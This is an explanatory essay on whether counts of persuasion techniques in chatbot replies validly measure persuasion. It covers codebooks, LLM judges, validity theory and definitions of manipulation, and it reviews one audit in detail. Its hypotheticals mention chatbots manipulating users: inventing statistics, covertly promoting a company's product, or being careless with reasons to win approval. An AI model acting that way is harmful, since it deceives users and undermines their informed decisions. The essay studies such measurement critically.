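# Telling Explanation from Persuasion in AI Output: The Validity of Technique Counts

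## What technique labels are meant to measure

A persuasion technique is a named way of influencing someone, such as appealing to logic, fear, or the authority of experts. Researchers often count these techniques to find out how persuasive or manipulative AI chatbots are. They start with a coding scheme, or codebook, which lists techniques with definitions and rules for marking them in a text. Human annotators or a large language model (LLM) instructed to do the job, called an LLM judge, then label the techniques they find in a chatbot's answers. The result is a rate, such as the share of answers that contain an appeal to logic. How much anyone can learn about persuasion from that rate depends on whether the labels pick out attempts to influence people or just the ordinary contents of a helpful answer.

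If someone trying to quit smoking asks a chatbot why nicotine patches work, it might answer that patches supply a lower, controlled dose of nicotine without the harmful chemicals in cigarettes, so the body comes off the drug gradually and the cravings ease. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) use nearly the same passage as a worked example in the instructions to their LLM judge in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, an audit of everyday conversations with five LLMs. They label it "Logical Appeal" on the grounds that the speaker reasons step by step "to show why their point is correct".

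The label has some basis, since the explanation may well make a reader more willing to try patches. But a pharmacology textbook could contain the same sentences, and its author might not care whether the reader smokes. The full answer in the worked example also opens by assuring the reader that science and real-world experience support every option on the list, which sounds much more like salesmanship but has no label.

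### From a concept to a percentage

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a measurement scheme from political science that separates the background concept (everything people mean by a word), an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. They complain that machine learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to an instrument. For technique counts, the instrument has several parts, so the full chain runs from concept to definition, codebook, labeller, label and reported rate, and errors can occur at every step.

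A definition can work in one setting and be too broad in another. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, labelled conversations in which one person tried to get another to donate to charity, and they defined a logical appeal as "the use of reasoning and evidence to convince others". In those conversations, one person's task was to convince the other. The nicotine answer also contains reasoning, but the labeller has to guess its aim. Many researchers don't define the concept they measure. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals for studies that use LLMs as measuring instruments, and found 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers. For 29 of the 50, the researchers only named the concept in a word or short phrase.

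Codebooks can also cause problems, because their written rules can contradict each other or leave out what the original coders knew. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) examined a codebook that sorts politicians' statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes. One rule classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, while another allowed credit for future actions, so a single sentence could satisfy both. After several rounds of training, the original coders had reached an agreement score of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published document reached about 0.43. The original coders had evidently learned a good part of the rules in training.

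A codebook may also lack a good way for the labeller to record that no technique is present. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), a study of charity dialogues, uses 41 labels for persuasion strategies and nine for other turns, such as greetings, logistics and "non-persuasive other". Those nine account for about 44% of the turns, even though one side is trying to raise money. The instructions for the judge in the *Spontaneous Persuasion* audit explicitly allow an empty answer, but all three of their worked examples contain at least one technique.

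The labeller may also not follow the codebook at all. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by shuffling definitions among label names, so that "rally", for example, might be defined as a march. On news reports of American protests, the model Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original labels 56% of the time. Fine-tuning on human-labelled examples improved ordinary accuracy but made the original labels even more frequent. Mistral-7B is a small model, and a stronger one might follow its instructions better. Still, the result suggests that a judge given the label "Logical Appeal" may mark anything logical, however carefully the codebook restricts the term.

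Better codebooks can improve a model's labels without making them fully consistent. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) found that richer guidance for coding political events raised the average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, from 0.457 to 0.633, but the models still changed some of their labels when only the order of the codebook changed. The choice of judge model can also affect ratings more than the wording of its prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributed 43.8% of the variance in a safety rating to the choice among three judge models and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt.

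Researchers check a judge's labels against human labels, which have faults too. Working with a second codebook, on political violence in Pakistan, Tai and Li found that humans had given different labels to near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. When Poungpeth and colleagues scored their judge, they counted a technique as present if either of two annotators had marked it. Under that rule, the judge's superfluous labels are less likely to count as errors.

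The last step is to summarize the labels. The audit counts a turn as containing persuasion if it uses at least one of 40 techniques, and 7,654 of 7,657 turns do. Under the same labels, 68.9% of turns contain Logical Appeal. Both figures are calculated correctly, but a reader who sees only the larger one gets a very different picture of the conversations.

### What makes a measure valid

Psychologists faced this problem decades before chatbots. They had tests for attributes such as anxiety but no agreed standard to check them against. A committee of the American Psychological Association worked on the problem between 1950 and 1954 and introduced the term construct validity. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), then explained the term at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is an attribute that researchers postulate but can't observe directly, such as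 anxiety or the persuasiveness of a text. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure.

Their example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to describe how well the test predicts sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might just as well measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition starts to look like a poor explanation. Technique counts have a similar alternative interpretation, which is that a high count reflects how much explaining an answer does. An audit has to collect evidence that would come out differently if that were true.

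Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure predicts an outcome it ought to predict. For persuasion, the natural criterion is belief change. Researchers can measure people's beliefs before and after a conversation, then check whether answers with more technique labels changed those beliefs more. Donations can also serve as a criterion when they are what the persuader sought.

Another consideration is discriminant validity, the degree to which a measure stays low for things that are not the concept. Campbell and Fiske (1959) gave the idea its standard form in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointing out that a test can fail because it correlates too well with a test of something else. Their classic case is a test of "social intelligence". Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while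 each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching part of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The scores showed little sign of a separate social intelligence. The equivalent for persuasion would be to run a coding scheme on encyclopaedia entries and medicine leaflets. If "Logical Appeal" turned up there as often as in campaign speeches, the label would be measuring reasoning rather than persuasion.

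Campbell and Fiske also wanted agreement to come from methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, which is weaker than validity. Two LLM judges with the same codebook and prompt are similar methods, whereas labeling text with a judge and measuring changes in readers' beliefs are very different ones.

The known-groups test takes less work. It checks whether a measure differs between groups that already differ on the concept. Cronbach and Meehl cite a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, whose makers showed that church members and people who never went to church scored differently. Going to church is not the same as liking it, so they expected only a rough match, but finding no difference would have been strong evidence against the questionnaire.

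The *Spontaneous Persuasion* audit allows such a test because it compared conversations under a plain prompt with conversations in which the models were told to be as persuasive as they could. Under the persuasive prompt, Logical Appeal rose from 68.9% to 77.4%. Framing, which means presenting something in a chosen light, rose by 18 points, and Reflective Thinking, where the chatbot asks users to think about their own reasons, fell by almost as much. So Framing responds to an instruction to persuade, but Logical Appeal responds rather little for a label that is supposed to mark persuasion. The share of turns with at least one technique can't pass the test because it was already 99.96% under the plain prompt. These differences may not come only from the instruction to persuade, since the persuasive prompt also told the model that it was an expert in simplifying complex information and the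 plain prompt did not.

### Validity in the testing of AI

In 2025 and 2026 several researchers applied these ideas to AI evaluation, mostly to criticize how rarely others used them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Desai and colleagues found that social scientists usually check an LLM's labels by comparing them with other labels for the same concept, which tests convergent validity. Researchers did this for roughly three-quarters of the 50 tasks, did no validation for eight, and rarely tested discriminant validity. For technique counts, discriminant validity matters more, because if the human annotators also think the nicotine answer is a logical appeal,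 a judge that copies them will score very well on convergent validity.

Scores drop when researchers run the harder checks. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to personality traits in LLMs that play the part of users. In 99% of 360 tests, different ways of measuring a trait agreed better than chance, but only 68% also met both requirements for telling that trait apart from the others. Similarly, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" statistical models extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for the size of the LLM. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) checked a personality questionnaire for LLMs against human ratings of how the same models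 behaved in conversation, and found a gap between the two.

Researchers disagree about which theory of validity suits machines. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for Cronbach and Meehl's theory, in which a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other things. A rival theory requires the construct to exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores, which is hard to establish for an LLM. Technique counts can do without that requirement, because we can predict that a good measure of persuasion will give low scores to reference works and higher scores to answers that change minds without settling whether a chatbot wants to convince anyone.

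### Counting a judge's errors

Tai and Li's summit statements show how to score a labeller. In a sample of 172, humans labelled 50 as "Descriptive", meaning that the speaker gave no one credit or blame. The LLM gave 70 that label and was right about 41 of them.

| | Human label: Descriptive | Human label: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM label: Descriptive** | 41 | 29 | 70 |
| **LLM label: other** | 9 | 93 | 102 |
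| **Total** | 50 | 122 | 172 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of items that truly have the feature, here 50 of 172, or 29%. Sensitivity is the share of those items that the LLM judge labels as having it, 41 of 50, or 82%. Specificity is the share of items without the feature that the judge correctly leaves unlabeled, 93 of 122, or 76%. Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that are correct, 41 of 70, or 59%. A researcher with only the judge's labels would report that 41% of the statements were descriptive, well above the true 29%.

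Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the judge. Tai and Li drew extra statements from the rarer classes, whereas about 60% of statements in the full collection are descriptive. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same there, precision would rise to about 84% without any improvement in the judge.

For persuasion labels, specificity is the share of ordinary explanations that a judge leaves unlabelled, so it is the relevant measure for the nicotine answer. Calculating it requires a reasonable number of texts that humans have agreed are not persuasive, and a study in which almost every text counts as persuasive has very few. The table also treats the human labels as correct, so it matters how well humans agree with one another.

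Raw percentages overstate how well labellers agree, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each called 95% of answers persuasive, at random, would agree about nine times in ten. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two labellers. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses the label, and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, the score behind the 0.78 and 0.43 above, uses the same idea and also handles more than two labellers, missing labels and graded ratings. Neither score measures validity, because two labellers could agree every time that an account of how nicotine patches work is an appeal to logic, and both could be wrong about whether it is persuasion.

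Evidence about technique counts should show whether the labels leave out ordinary explanation, whether labellers, human or machine, agree on where the labels go, and whether people who read answers given more labels change their beliefs more than people who read answers given fewer.

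## Definitions: when does an explanation count as persuasion?

Whether the nicotine answer is persuasion depends on the definition, and researchers who study AI persuasion use several. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen LLMs. In one test the model argues for eating less meat, and in another it plays a con artist asking for donations. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on a third. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25. Some of the disagreement arises because certain models refuse the manipulative tasks, but the kind of influence being tested seems to matter too. Rankings from tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, while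 rankings from tests of manipulation agreed neither with those nor among themselves. With eight tests this pattern is only suggestive, but it's a good reason to check how each researcher defines persuasion.

### Influence, intention and effect

The broadest definition of persuasion is anything that can change what a person believes. This suits chatbots because nobody has to decide what a machine intends. Health officials will care if millions of people come to trust nicotine patches after reading chatbot answers, even if nobody planned it. But almost anything can change a belief. A textbook chapter called *Persuasion* describes someone who sees a student asleep on a couch and decides to take a nap too. The sleeper has influenced the passer-by, but few people would call that persuasion. A labeller who applied this definition would only have to ask whether the text could change some reader's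 mind about something, so even a train timetable would count.

The literary theorist Kenneth Burke gave an equally wide definition in *A Rhetoric of Motives* (1950). In a passage quoted by his publisher, UC Press, he wrote that persuasion "ranges from the bluntest quest of advantage" through to courtship and beyond. He thought that all meaningful language persuades, partly because people come to share beliefs with those they identify with, often without noticing. This view has considerable merit. Calling smoking an addiction suggests treatment, while calling it a habit suggests willpower, and a chatbot has to call it something. Burke's definition is useful to a critic who wants to know how a text affects its readers, but it can't help a labeller tell explanation from persuasion, because it counts every answer as persuasion before anyone has read it. Burke would have expected the audit to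 find persuasion in nearly every turn, just as it would in an encyclopaedia.

Communication scholars usually narrow the definition by requiring an intention to influence. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* describes how Daniel O'Keefe looks for features shared by the cases that nearly everyone would call persuasion. He finds five: the influence succeeds, the persuader intends it, the other person has some freedom to refuse, it happens through communication, and it changes a mental state. Ordinary usage supports requiring intention. Someone who says "I persuaded Casey to take the course" implies that they meant to, and has to add "accidentally" if they didn't.

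Richard Perloff also requires intention. Kline's *Persuasion* quotes his definition, in which communicators "try to convince other people" to change their attitudes or behaviour in an atmosphere of choice. The textbook chapter *A Definition of Persuasion* points out that Perloff counts even a failed attempt as persuasion. O'Keefe requires success, so for him "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense.

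*Embracing Divergence* (Gass and Seiter, 2004) separates pure cases of persuasion from borderline ones, which allows for this kind of disagreement. O'Keefe's features also leave some cases unclear. In Worthington's example, a student lends her roommate a textbook because the roommate has threatened to evict her, and it's debatable whether she had enough freedom for this to be persuasion. The nicotine answer is borderline because it's unclear whether anything in the system corresponds to an intention, even though the answer uses words, the reader is free to ignore them, and they quite possibly change what the reader believes.

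Requiring an intention separates a patch salesman from a pharmacology textbook even when both use the same sentences, but the labeller then has to know the purpose behind the words. This was easy in the charity dialogues, because the researchers had told one person to seek a donation, but it's much harder for chatbots. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, argue that LLM text can't be classified by intention at all, because LLMs have no human-like intentions and most users don't know how engineers have shaped what the models write.

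That may be too pessimistic. A researcher could look for the purpose in the instructions a company gives its chatbot, or treat intention as a pattern of behaviour and check whether the chatbot keeps steering people towards patches however they reply. Both methods could work, but a labeller who has only a single answer can't use either, because the first requires access to the instructions and the second requires many conversations.

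The *Spontaneous Persuasion* audit by Poungpeth and colleagues defines persuasion as communication "intended to shift beliefs, opinions, or attitudes". It looks for persuasion in everyday conversations where nobody has asked the model to persuade, which is reasonable because models can influence people without being told to. But its count of techniques leaves out intention. One of the opening examples is a chatbot telling a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. The paper calls this social proof, the technique of pointing to what other people do or think. It's hard to say what the chatbot would be trying to make the student believe, other than that they aren't alone.

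Other researchers care mainly about whether minds change. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's attitudes, beliefs and even actions through conversation. On this definition, an answer that leaves every reader unmoved isn't persuasion, however many techniques it contains. Anyone worried about elections or health scares would probably want this definition. To apply it, though, a labeller would have to know what a reader believed before and after reading the answer, and what they would have believed without it, and the text contains none of this information. A researcher can still call a text persuasive if it usually changes minds, but only an experiment can show that it does.

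*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) defines persuasive language, for the purpose of labelling text, as a style of writing that aims to influence the reader and uses rhetorical devices, whether or not it succeeds. A labeller can see the rhetorical devices in the text but still has to guess the aim. The definition also distinguishes persuasion from convincing, which uses evidence and logical demonstration to get people to reason. It would therefore exclude the plain account of how patches work, which is an example of the most common technique in the audit.

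### Argument and explanation

Philosophers distinguish arguments from explanations, and the distinction bears directly on the label "Logical Appeal". An argument gives people reasons to accept a claim that is in doubt, while an explanation shows why a claim they already accept is true. Govier (1987), in *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, uses two cases from the philosopher Wesley Salmon to show how much the two can differ. If doctors are almost always right about which children will catch measles, a doctor's prediction is a good reason to believe that Susan will catch it, but it doesn't explain why. Conversely, a dose of radiation can explain someone's leukaemia even if fewer than 5% of people who receive that dose get the disease. Before the person fell ill, the dose would have been a very weak argument that they would get leukaemia.

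The wording rarely settles the matter, because people use "because", "so" and "therefore" for both. Take this sentence:

> Nicotine patches help people quit because they release the drug slowly, which keeps cravings down.

Suppose a woman stopped smoking with patches last year and wonders why they worked. She already accepts that patches help, so a sentence describing how they work is an explanation for her. Her brother thinks patches are a swindle, so for him the same sentence is an argument, because a plausible mechanism gives him some reason to think they might work. To tell explanation from argument, a labeller has to know what the listener already believes. The listener's previous message may show this. For example, someone who asks "Why do patches work?" rather than "Do patches really work?" takes for granted that they do.

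Some passages are both explanation and argument. The logician S. N. Thomas collected so many of these that he dropped the distinction from his textbook, and Govier agrees that some of his examples are genuine. One, from a report on cable television, is that the public could still shape the industry because it was new, had no massive vested interests and belonged to a field that governments had long regulated. Those facts are reasons to believe the claim, and they also explain why it's true. Govier still keeps the distinction, because good arguments and good explanations have to meet different standards, and a passage can meet both. Labellers whose codebook made them choose between "explanation" and "argument" would therefore mislabel some ordinary answers.

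Explanations can also change beliefs without being arguments. Robert Nozick, whom Govier discusses, pointed out that a successful explanation may lead people to believe the hypothesis it relies on. For example, the woman who quit smoking may have thought she missed the ritual, and now believes she missed the nicotine. So even a labeller who correctly identified every explanation couldn't assume that the explanations had not changed people's beliefs.

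Many listeners have no opinion yet, which further complicates the distinction. Dufour (2017), in *Argument or Explanation*, gives the example of a children's booklet on proteins, according to which the proteins in a crystal all point the same way and "therefore" send the same signal to a detector. Dufour had no view on either claim and couldn't tell whether the passage was an argument or an explanation. People who ask chatbots about unfamiliar subjects are often in that position. Some philosophers classify a passage by what the speaker assumes about the audience, but a speaker can be wrong about an audience, and it's unclear what a chatbot assumes. Dufour also notes that Thomas's hard cases are all short extracts from written texts, where the reader can't ask the author what they were doing, and someone labelling a single chatbot turn has the same problem.

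The audit's results suggest that this matters in practice. Poungpeth and colleagues took their opening questions from four Reddit forums, including explainlikeimfive, which is for people who want simple explanations. Logical Appeal appeared in 82.0% of the turns on that forum's questions, compared with 78.0% for marketing and 75.9% for politics. If the label identified attempts to persuade, it should appear more often for politics than for requests for explanations. The differences are modest and the topics vary in other ways, but we would expect this order if the label responded to explanation.

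### Three accounts of manipulation

Researchers usually define manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion. For Simon, persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them instead. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as a process in which the speaker is open about their goals, offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation, in the same paper, bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. An honest answer about patches closely fits this description of rational persuasion. A definition that counts rational persuasion as persuasion therefore needs another condition to exclude explanations, such as requiring that the speaker intends to persuade or that the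 claim is in dispute.

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. This explains why people feel used when they discover they were manipulated, but it doesn't easily account for guilt trips, which can work even on someone who recognizes them.

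Robert Noggle's account handles that case better. He thinks manipulation puts people into a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief, an exaggerated fear or more guilt than the situation deserves. Michael Klenk looks instead at the manipulator's attitude to reasons. On his view, a manipulator chooses whatever influence will work and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons, so someone can manipulate without hiding anything or lying.

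The same answer can count as manipulation on one of the three accounts and not on another. Suppose a company that makes nicotine patches runs a chatbot and tells it to recommend patches at every opportunity. A user asks about quitting smoking, and the chatbot accurately explains how patches work. For Klenk this looks like manipulation, because the company chose the answer to sell patches, and the answer contains good reasons only by luck. For Noggle it probably isn't, unless the user also comes away with a false impression, such as that nothing else works. The hidden-influence account is harder to apply, because the company has concealed its instructions but a sound explanation doesn't obviously exploit any weakness. If the chatbot added an invented statistic about how many people fail without patches, and the user didn't realize it was invented, the answer would probably count as manipulation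 on all three accounts.

A labeller would need different information for each account. For hidden influence, they need to know what the user noticed and which weakness the answer exploited. For faulty mental states, they need the facts about patches and some idea of what the user ended up believing or feeling. For Klenk's account, they need to know what led the system to produce its wording, and the best evidence for that is its instructions and training. A model trained to win users' approval might be careless in Klenk's sense even when everything it writes is true. The wording alone could make a labeller suspicious, but an honest pharmacist could give the same accurate answer about patches.

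### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, because it fails to respect a person's ability to think and decide. In their view, this harm is always present when someone is manipulated. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what someone believes or does and the change leaves them worse off.

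Process harm and outcome harm can occur separately. A chatbot that uses an invented death rate to frighten a smoker into quitting has manipulated the smoker, even though quitting improves their health. A chatbot that promotes a fake cure but convinces nobody has done only process harm. Muir and colleagues compare someone who loses money because of threats with someone who loses the same amount because of a friendly reminder of an earlier promise. The threats also cause fear and do more damage to the person's autonomy. A bad outcome can also occur without manipulation, as when someone reads an honest summary of the evidence and picks a treatment that goes badly.

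Technique labels can at best measure the process of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and how far people changed their beliefs and behaviour. They found that how often the model used the techniques didn't consistently predict how far people changed.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under two further conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

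These extra conditions keep the ban from being too broad. If the technique alone were enough, the ban might cover a health chatbot that exaggerates slightly to get people to stop smoking, as well as much advertising. The conditions also mean that a count of manipulative techniques can't show a breach of Article 5, because a regulator would need evidence about people's decisions and the harm that followed or was likely to follow.

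Developers still have reasons to measure the process, because before release they can observe a model's output much more easily than its effects on users. Akbulut and colleagues also set their threshold for harmful outcomes lower than the law does, partly because causing participants significant harm would be unethical, and partly because small harms to many people might add up to a large harm to society.

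### How people perceive influence techniques

Muir and colleagues instead asked people to judge influence techniques from the receiving end. They drew 42 techniques from earlier research and sorted them into seven groups, including pressure, appeals to logic and appeals to emotion. People in a pilot study didn't understand two of the techniques, conceding an argument and withdrawing a claim, so the main survey covered the other 40. The 164 participants, all in the UK, imagined someone trying to get them to do something for that person's benefit, such as hand over money, work for free or steal from an employer. They rated each technique on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how harmful it was and how well it hid the speaker's intentions.

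| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harmfulness | Hidden intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present logical reasons | 1.92 | 2.27 | 3.54 |
| Present information or evidence | 2.24 | 2.36 | 3.58 |
| Be friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 2.11 | 5.06 |
| Give compliments, praise or flattery | 3.64 | 2.39 | 4.13 |
| Elicit feelings of guilt | 4.49 | 4.56 | 3.13 |
| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 1.71 |

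Logical reasons came closest to pure persuasion, and threats closest to coercion. Participants thought that friendliness, humour and personal stories hid a speaker's intentions best and that threats hid them least, although Muir and colleagues had expected people to see persuasion as open and manipulation as hidden, as most theories do. When the researchers grouped the ratings statistically, two clusters fitted best, which they called "Persuasion" and "Manipulative-Coercion". The persuasion cluster was the more hidden of the two, at 4.12 against 2.53. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to the persuasion cluster and twelve to the other, while ten, including emotional pleas and promises of rewards, could go in either.

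This is only weak evidence against the hidden-influence account of manipulation, because the second cluster mixes manipulation with coercion, and a threat works only if its target notices it. The result for guilt is stronger evidence, since participants placed guilt just past manipulation on the scale and still thought it fairly obvious.

The survey also doesn't show whether people regard an ordinary explanation as persuasion. Participants knew from the start that the speaker wanted something from them, and the scale had no point for "not an attempt to influence me". Someone who thought presenting information was neutral could only call it persuasion or tick "don't know". Perceptions also varied by person, with those who most resent pressure on their freedom rating the techniques as more harmful, more effective and more hidden than those who resent it least.

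The most useful evidence on explanation comes from an earlier step, when two of the researchers checked their list by labelling transcripts of negotiations, charity appeals and online grooming, along with one conversation chosen because it contained no persuasion. Their agreement score was 0.97 out of 1, and they could label utterances in all four settings. Muir and colleagues took this as a sign that the list was broad enough to use anywhere. But for an audit it is a warning, because labellers can evidently agree very well on where influence techniques occur in a conversation without persuasion.

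### Testing a text-only scheme

A scheme that uses only the text must give identical answers identical labels. One way to test it against a definition is to look for two situations where a chatbot gives exactly the same answer but only one situation fits the definition. The table does this for the accurate answer about patches, with one small change for the faulty-mental-state account.

| Definition | Fits | Doesn't fit | Is the text enough? |
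|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that could influence belief, or all meaningful language | Every situation | None | Yes, but the label applies to everything |
| Rhetorical style | None, if the wording is plain | Every situation, if the wording is plain | Largely |
| Intentional attempt | The company told the chatbot to promote patches | The chatbot had no such instruction | No |
| Actual effect | The reader becomes more favourable to patches | The reader's view stays the same | No |
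| Argument | The reader doubts that patches work | The reader already knows that they work | No |
| Manipulation as hidden influence | The answer exploits a worry that the reader doesn't notice | The reader has no such worry | No |
| Manipulation as a faulty mental state | The answer adds a statistic that is false | The same statistic is true | No |
| Manipulation as carelessness about reasons | The company chose the answer because it sells patches | A health service chose it because it's sound advice | No |
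| Article 5 | No plausible case for an accurate answer | Every ordinary use | No, because the ban depends on decisions and harm |

Schemes that label only the text can apply definitions that look for a style or count everything as persuasion. For the other definitions, the text is evidence but not proof, and its strength depends on the technique. People rarely threaten someone without wanting something from them, so a threat is fairly strong evidence of an attempt to influence. Logical reasons appear in sales pitches, textbooks and answers to children's questions, so they are very weak evidence of one.

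Some of the missing information is easy to supply. A labeller who has the user's question can often tell whether a claim was in doubt, and one who has the chatbot's instructions can check whether anyone told it to promote something. Finding out whether the answer changed anyone's mind requires evidence from its readers.

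## Audits that find persuasion almost everywhere

Poungpeth and colleagues wanted to know how chatbots influence people who ask ordinary questions. Earlier researchers had mostly told a model what to argue for and then measured how well it argued, which is a poor guide to everyday conversations about topics such as insomnia or gluten. Poungpeth and colleagues instead simulated such conversations, with language models writing both sides, so they had no human readers to ask about the replies. They labelled the chatbot's replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques and found at least one in all but three of the 7,657 replies. They also found at least one in 63.4% of 372 comments that people had written on the same topics. The details of the method suggest that the near-total rate for chatbots comes mainly from the breadth of the list, although chatbots may still try to persuade more often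 than people do.

### Simulated users and simulated chatbots

Poungpeth and colleagues drew their questions from the Reddit forums explainlikeimfive, mentalhealth, AskMarketing and politics. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each forum and rewrote every post as a one-sentence question. One question was why so many people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. Another was whether a promotion service called PromoSM could get a YouTube channel suspended.

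A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles. Some simulated users asked factual questions or wanted advice, while others vented, argued, corrected the chatbot or told stories about themselves. Before each new message, this model checked whether the user had got the information they wanted, and ended the conversation if so. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 each played the chatbot, both with a plain prompt and with instructions to be persuasive. Forty questions, 15 styles, five models and two prompts made 6,000 conversations.

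The researchers prompted the user and chatbot sides separately, so that an instruction to argue, for example, would affect only the user's messages. They compared 211 conversations made this way with 211 in which one prompt produced both sides. The separate prompts produced more realistic chatbot replies, which were longer, more formal or polite, and had more bullet points.

The plain prompt is still a little odd, because it gave the model the conversation so far and asked for "the next response AI would make". The model was therefore writing lines for a character called AI, which may differ from how it would answer a real user. For example, it might exaggerate the habits people associate with chatbots, such as reassurance and tidy reasoning. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over directly to real conversations.

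### From a reply to a label

The LLM judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the five chatbots. Its instructions included a 2024 taxonomy of persuasion techniques. The judge had to identify "up to 3 prominent persuasive strategies" in a single reply, name each one, quote the relevant words and briefly justify the label. The instructions mention the context of the conversation, but the published template has a slot only for the reply. If the judge never saw the user's question, it couldn't use that question to work out whether anyone doubted the claim.

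The instructions include three worked examples, all about smoking. In the first, a chatbot comforts someone who has failed to quit, and the answer key lists Encouragement, Reflective Thinking and Social Proof. In the second, the chatbot confirms that smoking kills many people and gives the numbers. The key lists Evidence-based Persuasion for the numbers and Framing for the "good news" that quitting reduces the risk. It also lists Confirmation Bias for the words "Yes, death due to smoking is tragically common", so agreeing with a true statement counts as a persuasion technique. The third example is the nicotine answer, which is labeled only Logical Appeal.

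None of the examples shows a reply that should get no label. If a step-by-step account of nicotine replacement counts as persuasion, it's hard to think of a useful answer that wouldn't count too.

The limit of three labels also affects the results. The researchers introduced it because, in early tests, GPT-5 mini named more techniques than human experts did and Gemini 2.5 Flash named fewer. But under the limit, labeling one technique can mean leaving out another. Poungpeth and colleagues interpret the drop in Reflective Thinking under the persuasive prompt as a sign that the models had become more assertive and were steering users instead of encouraging them to think. That may be right, but some of the drop could have occurred because the third label went to Framing instead.

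To check the judge, two experts labelled 53 chatbot replies and discussed their disagreements. Their kappa was 0.847 when every label counted equally and 0.597 when every technique counted equally, which suggests that they agreed less on the rarer techniques. The researchers then tried three judge models, each with two prompts and three settings of temperature (how much chance enters a model's choice of words), and kept the best of the 18 combinations.

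The winning judge's precision was 58.3% even when a label counted as correct if either expert had given it, so about two in five of its labels matched neither expert's. The true precision may be somewhat lower, because the researchers chose the best of 18 combinations on the same small sample they used to report its score.

Despite this, a second score suggests that the headline result holds up. The judge's "accuracy" was 98.1%, or 52 replies out of 53, which presumably means that at least one of its labels matched an expert's in 52 replies. If so, the experts also found persuasion in at least 52 of the 53, and people applying this scheme to all 7,657 replies would probably have found a technique in nearly all of them too. The judge often chose the wrong technique, but the near-total rate seems to come from the scheme, which counts a reply as persuasive if it uses any of 40 techniques.

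It also follows that the sample contained at most one reply without a technique, which is far too few to estimate the judge's specificity.

### Are chatbots more persuasive than Reddit users?

To compare the chatbots with people, Poungpeth and colleagues collected the ten most upvoted comments under each of the original posts, 372 in all. Logical Appeal appeared in 22.6% of the comments and 68.9% of the chatbots' replies, and Framing in about 5% and 34.3%. People appealed to negative emotions more often than the chatbots did, by about ten percentage points, and more often offered non-expert testimony. They also made occasional threats, which no chatbot did.

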